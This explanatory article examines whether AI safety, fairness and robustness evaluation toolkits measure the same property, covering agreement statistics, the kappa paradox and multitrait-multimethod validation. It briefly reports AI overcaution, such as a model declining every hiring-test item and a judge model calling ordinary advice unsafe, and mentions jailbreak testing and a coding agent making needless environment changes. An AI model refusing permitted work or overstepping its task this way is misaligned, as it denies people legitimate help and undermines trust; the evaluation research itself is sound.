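# Do different AI safety evaluation toolkits measure the same property?

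## What do evaluation toolkits report, and what is a "property" of a model?

An evaluation toolkit is a software package that runs tests on an AI model and reports scores for one or more properties, such as robustness, fairness, explainability or safety. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use both in release gates, which are rules for deciding from evaluation results whether a model may go into service. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act also names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying a model's systemic risk. These uses assume that a score labelled "fairness" depends mostly on how fair the model is, and much less on which tool produced the score.

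New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared ten tools for measuring occupational gender bias by running them on the same ten language models. One is a hiring test in which the model must choose between two equal candidates, with no neutral option. Another, WinoBias, tests whether the model relies on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to, for example by assuming that a doctor is a "he". On both, zero means no lean, a positive score means a lean towards men or male stereotypes, and a negative score means a lean towards women. Mistral Large scored 0.00 on the hiring test and +0.83 on WinoBias, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored −0.62 and +0.11. The study sets no pass mark, but if an employer accepted any score within 0.2 of zero, only Mistral Large would pass the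 hiring test and only GPT-5.2 would pass WinoBias, so the employer's choice between the two models would depend on which tool it used.

### From test input to verdict

A verdict is a pass or fail, decided by comparing a score with a threshold. To produce the score, someone chooses test inputs, runs the model on them, applies a metric or a judge to each output, and combines the results. Two tools can differ at any of these steps.

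The most visible difference between toolkits is in their inputs. One test of "gender bias" may ask a model to choose between job candidates, while another asks it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In security testing, evaluators also choose a threat model (what the attacker knows and can do) and a number of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, reports that organisations differ on both, as well as on judges and reporting conventions. It found no single safety protocol that everyone applies across the leading models.

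Language models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the output is. Guey and colleagues set it to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, set it to 1 when they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. With multiple-choice questions, the evaluator must also decide whether to read the answer from the first token (a word or word fragment) that the model produces or from a separate answer line. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) recommends trying both, reporting the difference, and repeating the whole comparison with several wordings of the prompt.

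A judge is the rule, classifier or language model that decides whether a response counts as safe. Some benchmarks match the answer against a label, while others give it to a second language model, in which case the choice of that model matters. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), two language models received identical instructions for spotting flaws in records of AI agents at work. The task was not judging safety, but it used language models as judges in the same way. Their agreement on whether a tool had failed was 0.184, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.4 often counted deliberate problems with setting up the software environment as tool failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified them as part of the test. Repeated runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other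 much better, at 0.740, though this was only a rough check.

Refusals also need a scoring rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined every item of the hiring test. Scoring refusals as zero bias would rank it among the fairest models in the study. Guey and colleagues instead left it out of the ranking, and suggest reporting "declined" as a separate outcome.

Combining many marks into one score loses information, and different tools lose different information. Discrim-Eval, another of the ten tools, asks models for yes/no decisions about people while swapping the gender of their names. The swaps had large effects on single items, but in both directions, so the overall average was 0.00. Averaging the absolute values of the same effects would give a large number.

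The threshold can change the verdict even when every earlier step is the same. If a model shortlists 4% of male applicants and 2% of female applicants, the difference is 2 percentage points, which passes a rule that allows up to 10. But the ratio is 0.5, which fails the "80% rule", which requires at least 0.8.

### What each family of tools outputs

Robustness toolkits look for small changes to an input that make a model err, such as slight shifts in pixel values after which an image classifier mislabels a photograph. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, define the robustness $R$ of a model as the average, over many inputs $x$, of the smallest change $\delta$ that does the job:

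$$R = \langle \rho(x) \rangle_x, \qquad \rho(x) = \min_{\delta} d(x, x+\delta) \ \text{ such that the model errs on } x+\delta$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance. Nobody can find the true minimum in practice, so Foolbox runs attacks (search procedures) and keeps the smallest successful change. This is never smaller than the true minimum, and weak attacks make the model look more robust than it is. Rauber and colleagues ask users to state the software version, the inputs, the attacks, any non-default settings, the criterion for an error and the distance measure, because each can change the result. Foolbox followed an earlier package, CleverHans, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) offers attacks of the same kind along with defences. Users of such packages often fix the size of $\delta$ in advance and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly, so two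 robustness scores may be in different units.

Fairness toolkits compare how a model treats groups of people. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) had over 71 bias metrics at its release because "there is no one best metric relevant for all contexts" (Bellamy, Dey et al., 2018). Many are differences or ratios between groups, such as in the share of favourable decisions or the rate of false negatives. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, likewise computes metrics for each group. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, also labels the results fair or unfair. It divides each group's metric by that of a reference group and calls the result fair if it lies between $\tau$ and $1/\tau$, where the user picks $\tau$ (Saleiro, Kuester et al., 2018). The 80% rule sets $\tau = 0.8$, which accepts ratios from 0.8 to 1.25.

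SHAP and LIME, the best-known explainability methods, explain a single prediction, such as a rejected loan, by assigning a number to each input feature, such as income or age, for its contribution. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model that approximates the original near that input. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average contribution to the prediction over all possible orders of adding the features. Neither method sets a pass mark, and an unfair decision can have a clear explanation. Someone has to add a rule before an explanation can be used as a test, for instance that postcode may not be among the five largest contributions.

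Evaluation tools for language models include vulnerability scanners, such as Nvidia's garak, and safety benchmarks, such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Vulnerability scanners send a model batches of hostile prompts and run detectors over the replies. A common output is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that an evaluator counts as successful. The ASR depends on the evaluator's judge, so ASRs from different judges are not directly comparable, even when the prompts match.

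### Construct, reliability and construct validity

AI evaluation has borrowed vocabulary from psychologists, who have long had to measure things that nobody can see. A construct is the property that the makers of a tool want its score to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast it with a criterion, which one can observe directly. For example, the share of harmful replies to a given list of medical questions is a criterion, because one can count those replies. Trustworthiness as a medical adviser is a construct, so inferring it from the share of harmful replies requires an argument.

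Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when the model hasn't changed. Running the same items again is a weak test of it, since a model at temperature 0 will mostly give the same answers. Guey and colleagues instead split each tool's items in half and checked whether both halves ranked the models similarly. After a standard correction for test length, WinoBias scored 0.57 and the hiring test 0.56, the highest of the ten tools, where 1 would be perfect. But the hiring test has only 12 items, and its uncertainty interval runs from −0.54 to 0.97, so the disagreement between Mistral Large's two scores may be partly due to chance in which items were included.

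More items would help. To raise a test from reliability $r$ to a target $r^*$, one must multiply its length by

$$k = \frac{r^*(1-r)}{r(1-r^*)}$$

To reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring test would need about 38 items, which is easy to achieve. BiasLab, a tool by some of the same researchers, has 32 items and a reliability of 0.11, so it would need about 1,000.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is named after. High reliability does not guarantee it. A hiring test that scored each refusal as zero bias would give Claude Sonnet 4 the same result every time, without showing whom the model favours. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in the phenomena, tasks and scoring metrics that undermine claims based on the benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues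 add that validity depends on the claim as well as the benchmark. A benchmark can be a poor measure of trustworthiness and still support a narrower claim about the questions it contains.

### Three readings of "the same property"

Saying that two tools measure the same property may mean that they compute the same formula. This is the easiest meaning to check, since one can read the code or give both tools the same predictions. Two fairness packages that compute the ratio of selection rates should match to the last decimal, and if they don't, there is a bug or a difference in conventions. Attacks are harder to check, and Rauber and colleagues warn that implementations of the same attack often differ in many details and are not directly comparable.

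They may instead mean that both tools rank models in the same order. The tools can then use completely different formulas and units, and agreement is measured with a statistic such as rank correlation. The ranking is often what matters to a buyer choosing between vendors. It is not enough for a release gate, because two tools can rank ten models identically and still pass different numbers of them.

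Two toolkits measure the same property, in the strictest sense, if one underlying feature of the models causes both sets of scores. Matching rankings are weak evidence of this. If larger models follow instructions better and both tests reward following instructions, the rankings will match even if neither test measures safety. Psychometricians check for this problem using convergent validity, which requires measures of the same construct to correlate strongly, and discriminant validity, which requires them to correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of different constructs.

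The readings can also conflict when rankings differ. One formula can produce different rankings on two datasets, and two noisy tests with a common cause can produce rankings that hardly match.

### Reflective constructs and formative composites

Whether scores ought to correlate at all depends on what kind of thing the construct is. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, set out two models. In a reflective model the construct $\eta$ causes each indicator $y_i$:

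$$y_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the construct affects that indicator, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. Fatigue is an example, since a tired person tends to score high on every question about tiredness. If all the variables have variance 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72, while two loadings of 0.5 give only 0.25. Two tools can therefore share a cause and still correlate weakly.

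In a formative model the arrow points the other way, and the indicators $x_i$ make up the construct:

$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \cdots + \zeta$$

The weights $\gamma_i$ set how much each part counts, and $\zeta$ represents anything not on the list. The parts may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. The Apgar score, which Virginia Apgar developed in 1952, adds up marks of 0 to 2 for each of a newborn's skin colour, pulse, reflexes, muscle tone and breathing. *Measuring clinical findings* (Fava, Sonino and Guidi, 2025) describes the score as the pioneer of a family of clinical indexes whose parts need not be alike or one-dimensional.

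Using the wrong measurement model can lead researchers to reject a useful instrument. Westgate and Gomez-Pomar (2017) describe such a case in *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development*. Doctors score newborns for drug withdrawal on signs such as crying, convulsions and mottled skin, which do not correlate well. The low correlations make the existing scores invalid under a reflective model but are not a defect under a formative one, where strongly correlated items would only make the form take longer to fill in.

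Van Amelsvoort, Fleuren and Kant (2020) stress in *Improving measurement models in clinical epidemiology* that statistics alone cannot determine which measurement model applies. They illustrate this with paint solvent. If all the vapours in a room come from one tin of white spirit, their levels rise and fall together, so you can learn about the rest by measuring one. If the vapours come from separate sources, their levels may not rise and fall together, but the total exposure still matters. The right weight for each vapour then depends on the purpose, because the vapours that contribute most to toxicity may not contribute most to the risk of explosion.

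*Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, brings both the formative and reflective measurement models into AI evaluation. "Safety" as a whole looks formative. An AI model may leak private data yet refuse to help with weapons, and the two behaviors need not share a cause. A narrower construct, such as the tendency to refuse one kind of harmful request however the user phrases it, looks more reflective, so a low correlation between two tests of it is a problem for at least one of them.

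### Why disagreement alone does not show that a tool is wrong

Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that picked 150 people for preventive help from around 400,000 who had repeated contact with the criminal justice system. The model was fair by gender on the false omission rate, the share of people passed over who did reoffend, although 79% of the 150 it picked were male and 16% were female. Saleiro and colleagues prioritise the false omission rate because the programme offers help, so the harm lies in missing someone who needed it. For a punitive programme, they would look at false positives.

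Something similar may explain the clash over Mistral Large. Across the panel, tools based on a model's spontaneous text or its default interpretation of a pronoun tended to find male stereotypes, while the forced-choice hiring test found a lean towards women. Guey and colleagues conclude that two tools can both be right because they read "different channels of the same system". They call this the better-supported interpretation, not a proof, which seems the right level of confidence given such small item banks.

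Desai and colleagues explain that when two benchmarks for a loosely specified concept correlate weakly, one or both may be invalid, or each may capture a legitimate version of the concept, and there is rarely a validated third instrument to show which is the case. But if every low correlation could be explained by saying that the tools measure different parts of safety, no result would count against a tool. That explanation is convincing only when the makers of a composite have named its parts, and the weight of each, before seeing the scores.

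## How is disagreement between two tools measured?

Two safety tools can mark the same reply differently, rank models differently, or differ on whether a model passes, and agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. Suppose four tools (A, B, C and D) each mark the same 100 replies from each of four models (P, Q, R and S) as safe or unsafe, and a model passes a tool's test if that tool marks at least 80 of its replies safe. The table compares tools B, C and D with tool A.

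| Tool | Safe replies from P, Q, R, S | Same mark as A | Order of models | Same verdict as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 90, 86, 82 | – | P, Q, R, S | – |
| B | 79, 74, 70, 66 | 84% of replies | P, Q, R, S | 0 of 4 models |
| C | 82, 85, 90, 95 | 91% of replies | S, R, Q, P | 4 of 4 models |
| D | 95, 90, 86, 82 | 77% of replies | P, Q, R, S | 4 of 4 models |

Tool B flags every reply that Tool A flags and 16 more per model, so it ranks the models in the same order but fails every model that A passes. Tool C's flags overlap with A's as much as their totals allow. It agrees with A on more replies than B does and gives every model the same verdict as A, but it ranks the models in reverse order. Tool D flags as many replies as A but never the same ones, which can't be seen from the scores.

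We can compare two tools item by item only when both grade the same outputs, as two judges can. Two benchmarks with different prompts have no items in common, so we can compare only their rankings and verdicts.

### Four statistics and the questions they answer

Percent agreement answers the simplest question: how often do two tools give the same mark? If both pass $a$ cases, both fail $d$, and they split on the other $b + c$, it is

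$$p_o = \frac{a+d}{a+b+c+d}$$

Cohen's kappa asks how far this exceeds the agreement one would expect if each tool handed out its usual share of passes at random. With pass rates $p_A$ and $p_B$,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters.

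Spearman's correlation asks whether two tools put models in the same order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, and none of the $n$ models tie,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' research ability, shows how it can differ from agreement on individual items. Two language models, DeepSeek and Qwen, judged the same work by seven agent models. They agreed on 92.76% of nearly 9,900 pass/fail marks, with a kappa of 0.717, and their rankings correlated at 0.964. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of seven gives that figure, since $1 - 6 \times 2/(7 \times 48) = 0.964$. In most of their disagreements the same judge was stricter, as with tools A and B above, and a judge that is stricter with every model has little effect on their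 order.

Many comparisons of benchmarks instead use Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the two tools order alike minus the share they order differently. Tau is 0.905 for the same single swap. The choice of measure affects whether agreement counts as "high". *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) found that Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves, were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau for the same pairs of benchmarks. Yet one earlier study used a cut-off of 0.8 for both score and rank correlations, and another used 0.7 for ranks.

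Kendall's W asks whether several tools share a ranking. For $m$ tools and $n$ models, let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that model $i$ receives and $\bar R$ the average of these sums:

$$W = \frac{12\sum (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model ends up with the same total. Without ties, it is a rescaling of the average Spearman correlation $\bar\rho$ between pairs of tools:

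$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

Unrelated rankings therefore give a W of about $1/m$, not 0. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks and obtained a W of 0.10. This does not indicate even slight agreement, because four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, and a W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2. Unrelated rankings would give a W at least this high about 94% of the time (p = 0.94).

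None of these statistics measures whether a tool is right. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa and alpha measure how consistently two raters label items, so anyone choosing a judge should compare each candidate with the correct labels where these are known.

### How tools can agree on 90% of models and have a kappa near zero

Suppose two tools test 20 models. Each fails one model, but not the same one. They both pass the other 18, so they agree on 90% of models. Each has a pass rate of 0.95, which gives

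$$p_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

The agreement is slightly worse than we would expect if each tool had picked one model to fail at random. Suppose instead that the tools both pass nine models, both fail nine and disagree on two. They still agree on 90% of the models, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.8.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* demonstrates it with two examiners who gave the same yes/no rating to 53 of 60 eyes. They agreed on "yes" 52 times and on "no" once, and kappa was 0.18. When the agreements were changed to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and the seven disagreements stayed the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

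Safety data are often this lopsided. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six language models judged replies to requests for decisions about people and for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges agreed on whether a reply was a refusal 99.19% of the time in Telugu, with an alpha of 0.05, and 99.77% of the time in Arabic, with an alpha of 0.60. There were hardly any refusals, so a few replies could change alpha a lot. Some violations by coding agents are just as rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent made needless changes to its software environment in 0.17% of its code-writing tasks. At that rate, two judges could agree on nearly every task and still have a kappa near zero.

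A low value can also reflect a real difference in standards, as it did when the six judges rated whether the English replies were safe. They agreed 73.77% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out from the other judges by calling most of the replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement, which is sensible because the two can rank cases in opposite orders. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two classifiers of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. The classifiers agreed on 82.3% of one type of case, with a kappa of 0.35, and on 80.8% of another, with a kappa of 0.42.

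Some statisticians prefer replacements for kappa that stay high when nearly all cases fall in one category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that two of these, the AC1 index and the B-statistic, remain close to percent agreement even when kappa is negative. This is a doubtful improvement for a release gate, which exists to catch bad models, because the two tools in the worked example caught none of the same ones. But kappa is also fragile here, because it would have jumped from −0.05 to 1 if both tools had failed the same model. The four counts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ show this immediately and take no more space than a statistic and its caveats.

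### Thresholds, saturated tests and small panels

Thresholds can create disagreement between tools that rank models identically. In the opening table, A and B disagree on every verdict only because the same pass mark applies to both. If B's pass mark were 64, they would agree on all four. A low threshold can instead hide disagreement. With a pass mark of 50 for every tool, all four tools would pass all four models, even though tool C ranks the models in reverse order. Percent agreement would be 100%, and kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero.

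For example, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) scored 60 benchmarks on an index and sorted them into five categories, from "very low" to "very high". Changing how much the index depends on benchmark size left their order almost intact, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Most of those that moved went to a neighbouring category.

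Their index measures saturation, which occurs when the best models score close to a benchmark's ceiling and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. On such a test, one answer can decide the ranking. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of models that each got at least 171 of 180 questions right and differed by a single answer. Two saturated tests will therefore tend to give the same verdicts, because every model passes, but different rankings, because noise or ties determine the order.

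Saturation can also make two tools look less closely related than they are. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) compared AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a test that wraps harmful requests in a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). With one jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request and tied for first place. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, the correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. Averaging over three jailbreaks left no model with a perfect score, and the correlation rose to 0.72. Some of that rise may have come from having more data per model.

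Correlations are unstable when only a few models are tested. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 with a given order, so a result that high would arise by chance about 4% of the time. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, tested a predicted order of five models and got a correlation of 0.10. Its 90% interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. Correlations can also be unstable with somewhat larger panels. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, but it disappeared when they increased the number of models from 7 to 18.

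Perlitz and colleagues measured how much agreement between benchmarks depends on which models are compared, using more than 40 benchmarks. With small sets of models, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau across random subsets approached 0.25. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models chosen. They recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range of quality.

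Measured agreement depends on the range of models tested as well as their number. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agree less about models close in rank than about a random selection. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that shortened tests agree better with the full versions when models' scores are further apart. A panel that mixes very weak and very strong models will therefore make two tools look interchangeable, even if they disagree about the few leading models a buyer is considering.

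### The Fairness Disagreement Index

A single index of disagreement can go wrong in a more elementary way. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposes the Fairness Disagreement Index (FDI) to measure how far fairness metrics conflict, and tests it on face recognition. The data had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names: A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z. Alsayed acknowledges that these are not demographic groups, and the results can't show bias against any. They can only show how the index behaves. The groups' results were:

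| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (A–F) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B (G–L) | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C (M–R) | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D (S–Z) | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three metrics rank the groups in the same order of disadvantage, with group A doing best and group D worst. A good index of disagreement should therefore be close to zero here, even though some definitions of fairness do conflict.

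To compute the FDI, one rescales each metric so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For each pair of metrics $i$ and $j$, $D_{ij}$ is the average gap between their rescaled values across the groups, and $R_{ij}$ is the average gap between the ranks they assign. With $N$ metrics and equal weights, the index is

$$\text{FDI} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left( \tfrac{1}{2} D_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{ij} \right)$$

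The formula doesn't say which direction is good. High accuracy is good, while high error rates are bad. Rescaled accuracy runs 1, 0.71, 0.29, 0 from group A to group D, and the rescaled false positive rate runs 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1. The average gap is 0.707, and ranking the raw values gives opposite orders, with an average rank gap of 2. Replacing accuracy with the error rate (1 minus accuracy) makes a higher number mean a worse result on all three metrics, and nearly all the disagreement disappears:

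| Pair of metrics | $D$, raw values | $R$, raw values | $D$, higher means worse | $R$, higher means worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, false positives | 0.707 | 2 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Accuracy, false negatives | 0.690 | 2 | 0.024 | 0 |
| False positives, false negatives | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |

For the raw values, all the entries sum to 5.448. Dividing by 6 (three pairs, each weighted by a half) gives an FDI of 0.91. With all the metrics pointing the same way, the sum is 0.124 and the FDI is 0.02.

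Alsayed reports values of 1.14 to 1.10 for decision thresholds of 0.20 to 0.28, but a chart of the same groups uses a threshold of 0.50. The recomputation therefore doesn't reproduce the reported values or show which way Alsayed ranked accuracy when calculating them. It does show that the formula as written can indicate strong disagreement where there is almost none.

All four accuracies in the table of group results are impossible given the groups' error rates. Accuracy is 1 minus a weighted average of the two error rates, so group A's accuracy must lie between 0.95 and 0.97, but the table gives 0.90.

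Alsayed treats values above 1 as substantial disagreement, but the index has no fixed scale because rank gaps grow with the number of groups. When two metrics rank four groups in opposite orders, the average rank gap is 2. With ten groups it is 5, although Spearman's correlation is −1 in both cases.

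## How can one tell whether two tools measure the same property?

Two fairness tools may rank models similarly because both measure fairness, or only because both use multiple-choice questions. A single correlation can't show which explanation is right. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) addresses the same problem in psychological tests. It proposes measuring at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations.

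Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a combination of a trait, the property being measured, and a method, which is everything about the test that isn't specific to that property. Scores on an honesty questionnaire, for example, reflect both honesty and people's habits in answering questionnaires. On this view, reliability and validity differ only in how similar the measurements are. Reliability is agreement between very similar measurements of one trait, such as two halves of a benchmark, while validity is agreement between very different measurements of it, such as a multiple-choice fairness test and an audit of the decisions a model makes in use.

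### The matrix and its four comparisons

The multitrait-multimethod matrix (MTMM) contains the correlation between every pair of trait-method combinations. If the traits are properties of AI models and the methods are tools, it has four kinds of entry:

| Property | Tool | What the correlation reflects | Original term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability | Monotrait-monomethod |
| Same | Different | Convergent validity | Monotrait-heteromethod |
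| Different | Same | A shared tool, plus any real link between the properties | Heterotrait-monomethod |
| Different | Different | Whatever all the scores have in common | Heterotrait-heteromethod |

Scores for the same property from different tools should correlate well above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity. For discriminant validity, Campbell and Fiske add three requirements. The same-property correlations should be higher than those between scores that share neither property nor tool. They should also be higher than those between different properties measured by the same tool. Finally, the properties should relate to one another in the same way throughout the matrix. For example, if robust models tend to score high on fairness and low on explainability with one tool, they should do so with the other.

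Two tests of the same property should agree better than two tests with nothing in common. An American test of "social intelligence" failed this basic requirement in the 1930s. Its subtests for memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of mental alertness that used a different kind of task. The results therefore gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

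### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two toolkits each score a panel of models for robustness, fairness and explainability. The numbers below are invented. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between the two tools' scores for the same property are in bold.

| | Robustness 1 | Fairness 1 | Explainability 1 | Robustness 2 | Fairness 2 | Explainability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
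| Robustness, tool 1 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Fairness, tool 1 | 0.60 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Explainability, tool 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0.80) | | | |
| Robustness, tool 2 | **0.30** | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.80) | | |
| Fairness, tool 2 | 0.25 | **0.30** | 0.25 | 0.60 | (0.80) | |
| Explainability, tool 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.30** | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The two tools' robustness scores correlate at 0.30. That is barely above the 0.25 correlation between, say, tool 1's robustness score and tool 2's fairness score, and only half the 0.60 correlation between tool 1's robustness and fairness scores. A model's fairness score on tool 1 therefore predicts its robustness score on that tool better than its robustness score on tool 2 does, accounting for 36% of the variance (the square of 0.60) rather than 9%.

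We can estimate how much each influence contributes. Suppose every score has a variance of 1 and is the sum of unrelated parts: a general part $g$ common to all six scores, a part $p$ specific to the property, a part $t$ specific to the tool, and a remainder. Two scores correlate to the extent that they share parts, so

$$g = 0.25, \qquad g + p = 0.30, \qquad g + t = 0.60$$

This gives $p = 0.05$ and $t = 0.35$, so the property accounts for 5% of the variance and the tool for 35%. Swapping the 0.30 and the 0.60 would swap these shares. Of the remaining 35%, a reliability of 0.80 implies that 20 percentage points are noise, and the other 15 are repeatable but specific to one combination of property and tool.

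The general part is harder to interpret. It could arise because the properties are related, for instance if capable models do better on all three, or because the tools are related, for instance if both rely on multiple-choice questions. In either case, the tool accounts for more of each score than the property does. If we attribute the general part entirely to the properties, the property accounts for 30% of each score and the tool for 35%. If we attribute it entirely to the tools, the figures are 5% and 60%.

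Campbell and Fiske discuss a case of this ambiguity, a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial items. By one estimate, a general factor explained 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the items about 21%, and their subject about 11%. The general factor might have been practical experience from working in industry or, because both forms were multiple-choice, skill at taking such tests. Campbell and Fiske conclude that nobody could interpret the factor without adding more varied methods and less closely related traits.

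Real matrices can look worse than the invented one. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78. The ratings correlated with word-association tests of the same four traits at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings were reliable, but they probably reflected a general impression of each child more than four separate traits.

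Campbell and Fiske found that psychologists usually published only part of a matrix, covering either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one method. Either part can mislead. In the invented matrix, a reader who saw only the 0.60s might conclude that robust models tend to be fair, and a reader who saw only the 0.30s might report modest agreement between the tools without knowing that scores for unrelated properties agree almost as well.

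Even a full matrix doesn't fully explain why two tools fail to converge. Perhaps neither measures the property, or only one does. The property may also not be a single thing, with each tool measuring a tendency that appears only under its own test conditions. Correlations with other properties may help explain the disagreement. For example, if a "fairness" score tracks reasoning scores from unrelated tools, it may be measuring reasoning.

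### Correcting for unreliability

Noise lowers correlations, so two tools can measure exactly the same property and still appear to disagree. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus random error, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The errors then add to the variance of each score but not to the covariance between them. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities (the share of each score's variance that isn't error), the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{r_{xx} r_{yy}}$. Dividing by that factor undoes the effect:

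$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. With an observed correlation of 0.45 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, it gives

$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.6}} = \frac{0.45}{0.648} \approx 0.69$$

The divisor, 0.648, is also the highest correlation we would expect between these two tools. The hiring test and WinoBias have reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.57, according to Guey et al., so the expected maximum for that pair is about 0.56. For WinoBias and BiasLab, it is 0.25, because BiasLab's reliability is 0.11. A weak correlation with BiasLab is therefore almost no evidence that another tool measures something different.

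The correction has to apply to the whole matrix. In the invented example, where every reliability is 0.80, it raises 0.30 to 0.38, 0.60 to 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.31. Their order stays the same, so noise can't explain why the tool matters more than the property. Unequal reliabilities could change it. Campbell and Fiske warn that an unreliable second test can make the first appear to have a larger method effect than it does, because noise in the second test lowers the correlations between the tests but not those within the first.

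The correction also doesn't make a small study more precise. If the 0.45 came from 20 models, its 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.74. Correction would widen the interval to between 0.01 and 1.15, even if the reliabilities were known exactly, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The corrected estimate itself can also exceed 1. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, it would be 1.01. Reporting the observed correlation, the reliabilities and the corrected figure together is safest.

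### Factor models and why they often fail

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye. Later researchers tried to estimate the influence of traits and methods directly with confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies in advance which hidden factors affect which scores. In the most direct version, the score for property $p$ from tool $t$ is

$$y_{pt} = \lambda_{pt} P_p + \mu_{pt} T_t + \varepsilon_{pt}$$

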